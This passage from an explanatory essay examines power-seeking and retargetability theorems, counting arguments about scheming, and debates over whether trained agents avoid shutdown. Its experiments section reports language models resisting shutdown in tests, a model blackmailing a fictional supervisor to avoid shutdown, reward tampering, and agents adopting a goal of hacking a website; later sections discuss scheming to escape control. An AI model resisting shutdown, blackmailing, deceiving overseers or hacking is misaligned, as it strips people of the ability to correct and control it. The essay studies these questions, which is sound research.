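The factor of 3 is a lower bound. In a related case, Turner and Tadepalli assume that the player can also finish with both a sword and a key. If every item has a positive reward, holding both is better than holding the key alone, so an ideal agent would leave under all 24 arrangements.

Everything so far applies to an agent that already knows which final screen is best. Exhaustive search would require checking about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences of moves, so a real agent has to learn from experience. *DQN*, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer from that score that it never picked up the first key. The other items all lie beyond the locked door, so DQN would receive no reward during training, whatever values the designer assigned to the four items. All such reward functions therefore train the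 same policy, which stays in the first room, and no permutation can redirect it.

An algorithm that could explore three more rooms and bring back a sword would be more retargetable. If it stayed for the key because the key was worth more, swapping the two rewards would send it out for the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game, can find a much wider range of items and remember how to get back to them, so Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably more retargetable still.

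They trained no agents to support these claims. The factor of 3 comes from a theorem about an ideal maximizer, the conclusion about DQN is inferred from other people's published scores, and the conclusion about Go-Explore is an informal expectation.

### Whether better algorithms are more retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from these cases that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve. A useful algorithm can train an agent for many tasks, which suggests that changing the reward changes the result. If the only reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for the starting position, any reasonable algorithm trains an agent to stand still. Moving that reward to the end of the game doesn't change the agent a weak algorithm produces, but a strong algorithm would train an agent to win.

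Turner gives a similar example from the building game Minecraft, but notes that the theorems do not yet technically cover it. Suppose the reward depends on which part of a huge map the agent ends up in. A poorly trained agent would wander near its starting point under almost any reward function. A well-trained agent would usually have far to go, so it would tame a horse or travel through the Nether, a region where moving one block equals moving eight outside.

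The speculation is plausible where poor exploration is the obstacle, as it is for DQN. But the bandit shows that the definition doesn't measure skill, since an agent that barely explores can also be retargetable. Better exploration removes the bias toward outcomes that are easy to find, while other improvements to an algorithm can introduce new biases. For example, language models get much of their ability from predicting text before any reward training starts, and this leaves them far more likely to do some things than others.

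Those starting tendencies can block redirection much as the locked door did. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that common reinforcement-learning algorithms make no progress if a language model almost never produces the behaviour that earns reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this dependence by varying how likely a model is to produce one exact sentence before reward training begins. The experimenters set that likelihood by first training models on a mixture of responses, for example 20% the target sentence and 80% unrelated film quotes.

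Changing the reward changes the policy when the starting model already shows some behaviour that training can reinforce. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that looks ahead to the end, while models rewarded for the gain at each step behaved most like a short-sighted rule. Giving more credit for later gains moved the trained policies from short-sighted behaviour toward planning. Models still behaved like planners when the step-by-step reward was changed in a way that left the best overall policy the same. *PoEM* (2026) trained copies of one small language model on 20 rewards that a program can check, to predict what training on combinations of rewards would produce. Both experiments are evidence that reward can redirect training, but neither permutes rewards among outcomes or measures whether the resulting policies seek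 power.

### Reward and learned goals

Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with a reward function need not pursue reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it may have no interest in pressing it, because training has given it habits and aims that concern rubbish. On this view, the reward function is a schedule for shaping the agent and doesn't express how good each outcome is.

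The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replied that such proofs require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner's essay was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment.

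Turner has since given up the essay's argument that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022 but still does not expect it to emerge on its own, citing an Anthropic experiment in which a model tampered with its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

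The counting theorem still holds, because it requires only that changing the reward changes the trained agent's behaviour in the right way, but this limits where it applies. Reward can shape a policy only through situations that come up in training, so swapping the rewards of two states that the agent never visits doesn't change the network's weights. Outcomes that require disabling an off switch in the real world usually won't come up in training. Training can be retargetable toward them only if the rewards the agent does receive give it goals that carry over to new situations.

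Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable trained agents may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. In a footnote, they say that they use "reward function" loosely for whatever goals a trained agent has.

Turner had reservations about the 2022 paper when posting it online, more about how people would use the theorems than about the proofs. Turner still thought the results were informative about agents that choose actions by their consequences, but considered the usual worries about utility maximization "subtly misguided" and feared that sharing the paper would reinforce them. Turner also thought the 2021 paper on optimal policies had strongly encouraged readers to mistake reward for the agent's target, and that the 2022 paper encouraged this mistake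 less.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal that a reward function can represent, though this need not be the reward function the designers used. To deal with this possible mismatch, they change the parameter, holding the training reward fixed and permuting the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training.

One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The agent's behaviour in training fits two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

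The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the reward of a *recurrent* state repeatedly by returning to it. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent can reach such a state in one step and stay there. The discounted visits add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must therefore be at least ten times as high as the other state's, so swapping the two rewards makes continuing better than shutting down.

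A swap of this kind works for every recurrent state whose discounted visits add up to more than 1. When γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away. When γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. Each qualifying state adds 1 to *n*, so with 99 of them, at most one goal in a hundred in any orbit favours shutdown.

The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, which favors carrying on, and the result also requires that rewards are never negative. Suppose instead that every reward lies between −2 and −1, and that γ = 0.9. Shutting down then gives a return of at least −2, while carrying on forever gives a return of at most −10, so the agent shuts down under every permutation. An agent that learned to treat each further step as a penalty would therefore shut down instead of carrying on.

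Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that the shutdown state was not among those states. The second condition fails if developers include shutdowns in training and the agent complies. The reward for shutting down then helps to explain the agent's training behaviour, so swapping that reward for another may give a goal that no longer fits the behaviour. The proof does not apply in this case, although the agent might still resist shutdown in a new setting.

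The remaining assumptions are finite numbers of states and actions, a sufficiently high γ, and a learned goal that is equally likely to be any member of the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar present these as simplifications for later work to relax. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes the result as analytic, not experimental, and says that it replaces the idealization of optimality with one of compatibility with training. This description is fair, since the theorem no longer assumes that the agent wants the training reward but still treats it as an optimizer of some fixed goal.

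### Experiments on trained models

Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because the agent could not keep itself running against its designers' wishes. Language models have since prevented their own shutdown in test environments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

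Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut their rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also explained how to comply, the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. These experiments changed only the instructions given to trained models, so they don't show how a training process responds to its reward.

It is also hard to tell why a model resists. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent its shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) observes that in this study's scenarios, which were tested on 16 models, a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully. The review concludes that the evidence does not yet show whether the models were preserving themselves as a means to an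 end or responding to the scenario in a simpler way. *SurvAIval* (2026) adds that existing studies measure different behaviours in different models and environments, which makes their results hard to compare.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) addresses the question more directly by following one model through training. It tests 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model that its developers trained first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could verify. Each version responded to the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and another language model judged whether the response contained instrumental reasoning.

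| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the example answers to 22.4% at the end. The fall in the smaller model is statistically significant, although the paper reports two p-values for the same test (*p* = 0.015 and *p* = 0.009). The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model.

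These numbers are evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that pointed the other way, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

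Neither result contradicts the counting theorem, because both come from following a model as training continues, without permuting the rewards, and the theorem does not predict what happens under any single reward function. In addition, the OLMo benchmark scores what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it would do as an agent.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) did change the training itself. The experimenters taught models to argue for their own continued operation, then tested them in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. The behaviour carried over best when the training examples stated first-person reasons for continuing to run. This shows that self-preservation can generalize once it is taught, whereas the theory predicts that it will appear under most rewards that have nothing to do with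 survival.

A direct test would keep the starting model and the environment fixed, retrain the model under many permutations of the outcome rewards, and count how many of the resulting policies avoid shutdown. If training reliably finds the best long-run behaviour, then in the junction environment with four resting states, for example, at least three policies should avoid shutdown for every one that chooses it. None of the experiments above has this design, although Turner proposed checking in simulation how easily different rewards redirect a training process. Turner also noted that very capable models might complicate such a check by pretending that training cannot redirect them, so that people would be more willing to deploy them.

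## What "most parameter settings" says about the agent that gets built

Suppose someone ran the retraining experiment and three out of every four permuted reward functions produced an agent that avoided shutdown. A developer who trains one agent on one reward function would still not know how likely that agent is to avoid shutdown, because the counting theorem compares numbers of settings, and estimating that likelihood also requires the probability of each setting.

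### Turning a count into a probability

Let *w*(θ) be the probability that the designers end up with setting θ, given that they end up somewhere in its orbit. The probability that the procedure chooses from *B* is then the sum of *w*(θ) × *f*(*B* | θ) over the orbit.

If the orbit has *N* members and all of them are equally likely, every weight is 1/*N*. The probability that the setting favours *B* is then just the share of the orbit that favours *B*, and the theorem becomes

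P(θ favours *B*) ≥ *n* × P(θ favours *A*).

The inequality holds in each orbit, so it also holds when we average over orbits, whatever their probabilities. We therefore don't need to know which orbit the setting belongs to. Pac-Man's designers might be far more likely to use the utilities 10, 5 and 0 than 1000, 500 and 0, but the inequality still holds on average if they are equally likely to use each arrangement of the same three numbers.

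The maximizer keeps Pac-Man alive under four of the six arrangements, so if all six are equally likely, Pac-Man survives with probability 4/6. Now suppose the designers choose each of the two arrangements that favour death with probability 0.45. The other four then have a combined probability of 0.10, so Pac-Man survives with probability 0.10. Four arrangements still favour survival and two favour death, and the maximizer is still 2-retargetable.

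The proof of the theorem also gives a weaker guarantee for unequal weights. Suppose that each setting that favours *A* is at most *r* times as likely as each of the *n* settings that the permutations turn it into. Together, those *n* settings have at least *n*/*r* times its probability. The results of the permutations never coincide, so we can add up over all the settings that favour *A*:

P(θ favours *B*) ≥ (*n*/*r*) × P(θ favours *A*).

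If the remaining 0.10 is split evenly, each arrangement that favours a fruit has probability 0.025, so *r* is 0.45/0.025 = 18. The guaranteed odds of survival are 2 to 18, which is exactly 0.10 to 0.90. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown instead of two, the same *r* would still guarantee odds of at least 55 to 1 against shutdown. A large *n* can therefore offset a mild preference for *A* among designers, but however large *n* is, a strong enough preference will outweigh it.

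### Grounds for equal weights

Equal weights would be correct if the setting came from a process that ignored the labels. If Pac-Man's designers wrote 10, 5 and 0 on cards, shuffled them and dealt one to each outcome, every arrangement would have probability 1/6. But real designers look at the labels, and they give the cherry a high reward because they want Pac-Man to eat it.

Without a process like this, the usual ground for equal weights is ignorance. Under the *principle of indifference*, someone who has no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally probable. Tarsney's random agents satisfy a version of this by definition. Turner gave an informal version when he wrote about satisficers, which is that the more ways designers could have gone wrong, the more likely it is beforehand that they did. If *B* is much larger than *A* and most of *B* is bad, there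 are many bad settings for every good one.

The strength of this argument depends on what the designers know. A four-digit lock has 9,999 wrong codes and one right one, but its owner can open it because they know the code. Turner listed detailed advance knowledge of the objective as one way to avoid the conclusion. In a deliberately contrived example, a green pixel appears whenever the agent has sought power, and the utility function gives 0 to any history that contains a green pixel. Turner thought it risky to rely on such knowledge, because much of the difficulty of alignment is that designers don't know what an objective will lead to.

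That difficulty is the best reason to give parameter settings roughly equal weight. Designers know which numbers they typed in, but they may not know which outcome those numbers make best for an agent that can find plans they never thought of. If they knew nothing about this, the numbers might as well have been shuffled at random. In practice they know something, especially if they have watched the agent in training.

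Krakovna and Kramar assume less ignorance than this. They give equal weight only to the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, so the designers can know everything about that behaviour, as long as they have no idea how the goal extends to new states.

The weights can also favor *B*. Hardly anyone designing a reward for Pac-Man would give death the highest value, so a competent Pac-Man would survive more often than four times in six. Similarly, people mostly build agents to do jobs, and an agent that immediately shuts itself down can do few of them. A developer may therefore have good reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown, but this reason comes from knowing what people want agents for. It would hold even if as many parameter settings led to shutdown as to avoiding it.

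### One decision, several counts

Someone who accepts equal weights still has to decide which possibilities to weight equally. Suppose again that Pac-Man picks the outcome with the highest utility, and that the utilities are all different. The table shows three ways to describe the same fork. In the last one, Pac-Man can die in any of five poses, and the utility function can give each pose a different value.

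| Outcomes that can have different utilities | Ways to die | Ways to survive | Probability of survival with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| death, survival | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| death, cherry, apple | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| five death poses, cherry, apple | 5 | 2 | 2/7 |

The mathematics is correct in every row. The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given and does not say which list to use.

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* compares this kind of problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle,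 the probability is 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and "a random chord" doesn't specify which set to use.

An artificial agent's design sometimes determines which parameter settings are possible. The reward function in Montezuma's Revenge could give a separate number to every final screen, or it could depend only on which items the player holds. In the earlier example, with 50 times as many screens outside the first room as inside it, an ideal agent leaves the room with a probability of at least 50/51, or about 98%, if every screen has its own number. With the four item rewards, the probability is 75%, or 100% if the player can also finish with both a sword and a key.

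Developers usually reward things they can name, such as items, points or finished tasks, so the smaller counts are closer to practice. Their choice of reward features already reflects much of what they know. For example, a developer whose only features were "is in the first room" and "is outside the first room" would get an even split.

The set Θ of allowed settings raises a similar problem. Turner and Tadepalli note that their presentation of the simplest version of retargetability does not yet cover which parameter inputs are plausible. The full definition can leave implausible settings out of Θ, but it counts all the remaining settings equally, so a reward function that designers often use counts the same as one they would almost never use.

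### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the dependence on description to argue against the 2021 theorems. The example starts with the junction environment, where an agent can shut down, go left or go right, and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. The states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

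If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that at least as many variants of any reward function favour entering Dreamland as favour entering either room. The majority can be very large. Suppose the agent can rest in any of Dreamland's 97 states, while the two rooms still have three resting states between them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would then enter Dreamland in 96% to 97% of the variants in which all the rewards differ.

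Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two responses, both of which weaken their case. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and count sheep, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second response but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a hundred states of counting sheep matter no more to the agent than one shutdown state, it is unclear why the number of states should help us predict whether the agent avoids shutdown.

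The first response has less of a downside than Thorstad suggests, because the fix might not work outside the model. Developers want agents that do useful work, so they would probably retrain any agent that went off to Dreamland until it stopped. A real Dreamland would also run on a computer that someone could unplug, so an agent that wanted to go on counting sheep would have some reason to prevent that.

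The counting argument still works for the second response if we count reward features instead of states. Suppose the reward function gives one number to being asleep, which covers all of Dreamland, and a separate number to each state in the rooms. When we permute these numbers, the agent enters Dreamland in 20% to 25% of the variants, exactly as often as it chose shutdown in the original environment. Adding more dream states doesn't change this, because they all get the same number.

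But the same method can shrink the count for the rooms. If the reward function registers only whether the agent is asleep or awake, there are only two values to permute, and the split is even. To argue that most reward functions still favor avoiding shutdown, a defender has to assume that they usually distinguish between the things an agent can do while awake, but not between its dreams. This is plausible because people who train agents care about what happens in the world, but it is an assumption about people that doesn't follow from the theorem.

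Counting by features therefore answers the Dreamland example but supports Thorstad's broader conclusion from it, that showing agents would seek power in a problematic way requires substantive assumptions about how they work and how people train them.

### The values an agent could have had

Thorstad's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Suppose an agent in the original junction environment values shutdown at 3, the two further states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It shuts itself down. If shutdown swaps values with a state on the left or right, the agent goes to that side instead. These values have 1,680 different arrangements, and an agent that maximizes long-run average reward strictly prefers shutdown in only 321 of them, or about 19%.

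Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". The agent acts on the values it has, so the other arrangements play no part in its decision. Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make them relevant is to say that the agent was lucky, because with slightly different training it could easily have had one of them. If we train many such agents, then, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

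Thorstad doubts that the other arrangements could easily have come about, and gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values gives someone who wants to rob old ladies, but it was not just luck that Thorstad didn't become that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible arrangements of the values, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Adding more crimes would increase this majority, but it would not make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

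Defenders can reply that the count is meant to guide people who don't yet know what values the agent will have, not to describe the agent's psychology. We can be confident that the old lady is safe because we know a lot about how people grow up and what they come to care about, which makes the weights on different parameter settings extremely unequal. Whether training makes the weights similarly unequal for an AI system is the question in dispute, so the analogy can't settle it.

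Thorstad gives some reasons to expect unequal weights. A superintelligent agent could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons, which shows that a model can understand what people want even when the instruction is badly worded. But a model can identify the right action without taking it, so its answers are limited evidence of how it will act.

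Krakovna and Kramar's version strengthens the defenders' reply because it covers only goals that, like the two in CoinRun, would have produced the same behaviour in training. An agent could more plausibly have ended up with a different goal from this group than Thorstad could have ended up as a murderer. But even if several goals fit the training data equally well, training may be much more likely to produce some of them than others.

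### The dispute over counting arguments

Researchers have argued about this last point mainly in connection with *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape their control and gain power. A report by Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting scheming. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, but a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well for strategic reasons. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

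*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responded with a parody. A neural network that generalizes beyond its training examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes them can do almost anything on new inputs. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that memorizes.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the examples. Functions that get most of the remaining problems wrong outnumber the rest by a factor with roughly 185 million digits, but training still found a function that generalizes.

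Training can also reach the bad networks. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. They were also close to the path that ordinary training took through the space of possible weights, which ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

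In the addition example, the *n* from the earlier inequality was astronomically large, but training's bias toward functions that generalize was even larger. We can therefore infer very little about what training will produce from a large *n* alone.

#### What the parody means for the power-seeking theorems

The parody does not apply directly to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, because they count the reward functions that people might use in training, while Carlsmith counts the networks that training might produce. Any tendency of training to produce some networks rather than others is already part of *f*. If that tendency kept the agent in the first room whatever the rewards were, the training process would not be retargetable and the theorem would not apply to it. Using the theorem to make a forecast is still a problem, because people don't choose reward functions at random.

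Krakovna and Kramar are more open to this criticism, because they apply equal weights to what training produces. The addition example shows how badly this kind of assumption can fail, but not whether the failure would make an agent more or less willing to shut down. A preference for simple or familiar goals could do either.

Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the principle of indifference, which they reject in general. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way. If we applied the principle to every orientation a die could come to rest in, we would expect dice to land balanced on a corner. To avoid such results, the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle only to variables that explain others, not to the variables they explain.

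Belrose and Pope don't accept this proposal, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. These people treat a goal as a separate part of an AI system that explains its behaviour, whereas Belrose and Pope think talk of goals just summarizes patterns in behaviour. In their example, a hospital program asks a language model for many possible surgical plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the program will pick one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits. Counting possible internal goals would be a poor guide to what this program does.

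Under Huemer's restriction, the power-seeking theorem does better than the argument about schemers, because a reward function helps explain the policy that training produces. But designers choose a reward function for reasons, and those reasons are the kind of information that makes indifference inappropriate.

#### Replies to the criticism

Carlsmith replied to a draft that a looser argument is more compelling, namely that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that the same could be said of memorizing. This shows that the looser argument is weak, but its conclusion is also much more modest than the strict argument's. Somebody who knows little about a new training method could reasonably take a risk seriously without expecting it to happen.

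Another reply is that memorizing used to be a serious problem, and networks now avoid it because researchers learned to prevent it. On this view, Belrose and Pope compared a solved problem with an unsolved one. Their evidence that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones weakens this reply, because room for more bad functions did not make the problem worse. Still, researchers could test networks on new data and correct their methods, which may be harder with a model that is trying to deceive them.

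A third reply is to count settings of a network's weights, or programs weighted by their length, instead of functions. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) reports that the researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always counted in one of these other ways. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, so one function among many can still take up a large share of the possible settings. Turner accepts that settings are more suitable to count, and cites evidence that these shares predict fairly well which functions training finds. But nobody knows what share of the settings leads to scheming, and Turner says Hubinger agrees that we don't understand the space well enough to make such arguments effectively.

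In the discussion under *counting arguments in ai safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of describing the possibilities, unless someone built very specific information into the description. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs were useful in the conditions where those animals evolved.

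The two agreed on more than the exchange suggests. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, which weakens as the count departs from how developers actually train these systems. The commenter thought almost all the work lies in finding out how training details change the odds. This position is more defensible than treating the count as a forecast or as worthless. We can use the count to work out how strongly the design process must favour a rare result for that result to become likely, but we have to study the process to find out whether it does.

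### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner and Tadepalli wrote in their 2022 paper that, if their speculation about learned goals is right, advanced reinforcement learning will produce agents that tend to seek power under most reward functions. They also said that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. An agent can have good reason to stay switched on, as in their example of a robot that makes maps for people who want it to finish the job.

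By 2024, Turner no longer considered such counts useful evidence of risk. In the 2024 memo, which drew on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, Turner concludes that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that language models will start scheming after ordinary training on text and human feedback. In a footnote, Turner claims to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both power-seeking papers as examples. Turner also regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems in the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward.

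The memo criticizes the use of the theorems and finds no error in their proofs. It also sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Turner remained worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. For those systems, the argument about inputs is still somewhat persuasive, because a developer who can train an agent for many different jobs has a training process that responds to its rewards. But the developer chooses the jobs, so estimating how many of these agents would seek power requires knowing which jobs people choose and what agents learn from them.

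In September 2024, Turner reported feeling less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and attributed most of the remaining risk to misuse. In a talk for a 2025 college reunion, published as *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, Turner gave a subjective estimate of at least a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction. Turner argued that a system much smarter than any person, with goals that conflict with ours, could exploit weaknesses in society and gain enormous influence. Turner did not use the counting theorem to support any step of this argument.

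In the talk, Turner also considers whether large numbers of such systems would try to overthrow human control. Turner describes this as the question behind the 2022 thesis and answers that "it depends on the way the machine makes decisions". Turner adds that getting an AI system to prioritize the goals its designers intended is probably not hard as a computer science problem. If that is right, designers are much more likely to end up with some settings than others.

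## Does the formal property capture retargetable search?

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The drone performs *retargetable search* in the informal sense, meaning that it looks for ways to reach a target and would do so equally well if given a different target. The formal definition only compares how often a procedure chooses from two sets of outcomes, so some procedures meet it without searching for anything, and some capable planners fail it.

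### What the informal idea requires

The drone's delivery address is one entry in its memory, and overwriting that entry changes the target without affecting how the drone flies. If targets didn't have to be replaceable in this way, having one would mean very little, as the commenter nostalgebraist argued under the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. The post summarizes evidence that small networks of the type behind language models can learn from examples in their input by taking steps of gradient descent on one particular measure of error. Another commenter saw this as strong evidence that trained networks can contain optimizers. In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that these networks take the right steps for that one measure and don't perform gradient descent in general. If an optimizer doesn't have to be able to adapt to a new objective, then every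 program is an optimizer, because whatever a program does maximizes some function.

The formal definition separates the parameter from the rest of the procedure, but whoever applies the definition decides what the parameter is. Suppose a ball sits where three straight ramps of equal length meet, and rolls down the steepest. If the parameter is the list of heights at which the ramps end, the ball behaves like a utility minimizer, because it goes to the end with the lowest height. With one ramp in *A* and two in *B*, it is 2-retargetable from *A* to *B*, like Pac-Man. Flint's contrast between the ball and the vase robot therefore depends on requiring the change to be small.

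*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out a related difficulty with Flint's own version. In a causal model of a system, changing almost any variable changes the outcome, so being able to redirect a system does not show which part of it makes the decisions.

The drone must also stay competent after the change, and its operator must be free to choose the new address. The formal property guarantees neither. For example, suppose a rule picks death if death has strictly the highest utility and otherwise picks the apple. The death–cherry and death–apple swaps redirect this rule exactly as they redirect a maximizer, so it is 2-retargetable. But no setting makes it choose the cherry, and a designer who gives the cherry a utility of 10 and the apple 0 still gets the apple.

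Someone other than the designer, or even an AI, can choose the target. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave them that goal.

Some authors also require a search inside the system. The forum post *Searching for Search* (2022) considers systems that search according to an explicitly represented objective. A chess program that examines possible moves and compares the resulting positions clearly qualifies. But the post concedes that the range of search algorithms is probably much wider than the familiar examples suggest, and that "we don't even know what 'search' is". The formal property depends only on *f*, the probability of each choice at each setting, so it cannot require anything about what happens inside the system.

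### Rules that pass without searching

The random chooser ignores its parameter. It is trivially retargetable because no setting makes it favour death, but it has no target, so it fails every informal requirement.

The numbered rule responds to its parameter, picking *A* at only one of its six settings. It is 5-retargetable, which is more than Pac-Man's maximizer, but its numbers don't describe a goal. A four-digit lock is a more extreme case. Here *A* is the lock opening, *B* is the lock staying shut, and the parameter is the code entered. Swapping the right code with each of the 9,999 wrong ones gives 9,999 permutations with different results, so the lock is 9,999-retargetable from opening to staying shut.

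When settings like these are only labels that a permutation can rearrange in any way, the property holds exactly when at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*, so the theorem just restates its assumption. Suppose that *a* settings favour *A* and at least *n* × *a* favour *B*. We can pick *n* separate groups of *a* settings from those that favour *B* and, for each group, choose a permutation that moves the *A*-favouring settings onto it. The procedure is then *n*-retargetable.

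Utility functions are different because the permutations have to relabel outcomes. Six numbered settings can be rearranged in 720 ways, but relabelling three outcomes rearranges the six utility functions in only six ways. This is why a procedure in an earlier example could favour the fruits by four to two without being 2-retargetable. It would have been 2-retargetable if we had numbered the same six settings and allowed every rearrangement. The definition is therefore closest to the informal idea when the parameter assigns values to outcomes, and it has little content when the parameter is an arbitrary code.

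### A capable planner that fails

Suppose a delivery robot can stay on its charger or do one of two jobs. To spare its motors, it stays unless a job is worth over 1 point more than staying. Apart from this bias, it plans perfectly. *A* contains staying and *B* contains the two jobs, so the robot is the earlier maximizer with a fixed bonus for *A*, and here the bonus makes sense.

The robot's owner can steer it to any option by giving that option a utility of 10 and the others 0. Changing the utilities doesn't affect its skill at planning, so it meets the informal requirements about as well as the drone does. But with utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, no job can beat staying by more than 1, so the robot stays on its charger in all six arrangements. No permutation redirects it, so it fails the definition.

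The failure makes little difference at most settings. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 100, a maximizer stays on its charger in 33.3% of draws and this robot does so in 34.3%.

The robot also becomes 2-retargetable again if the allowed settings include only utility functions whose best option leads the second-best by more than 1 point. This excludes about 3% of the draws. In the rest, the robot stays only if staying is the best option, and swapping the utility of staying with that of either job gives that job the same lead.

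### A lookup table, a minimizer and a moved ghost

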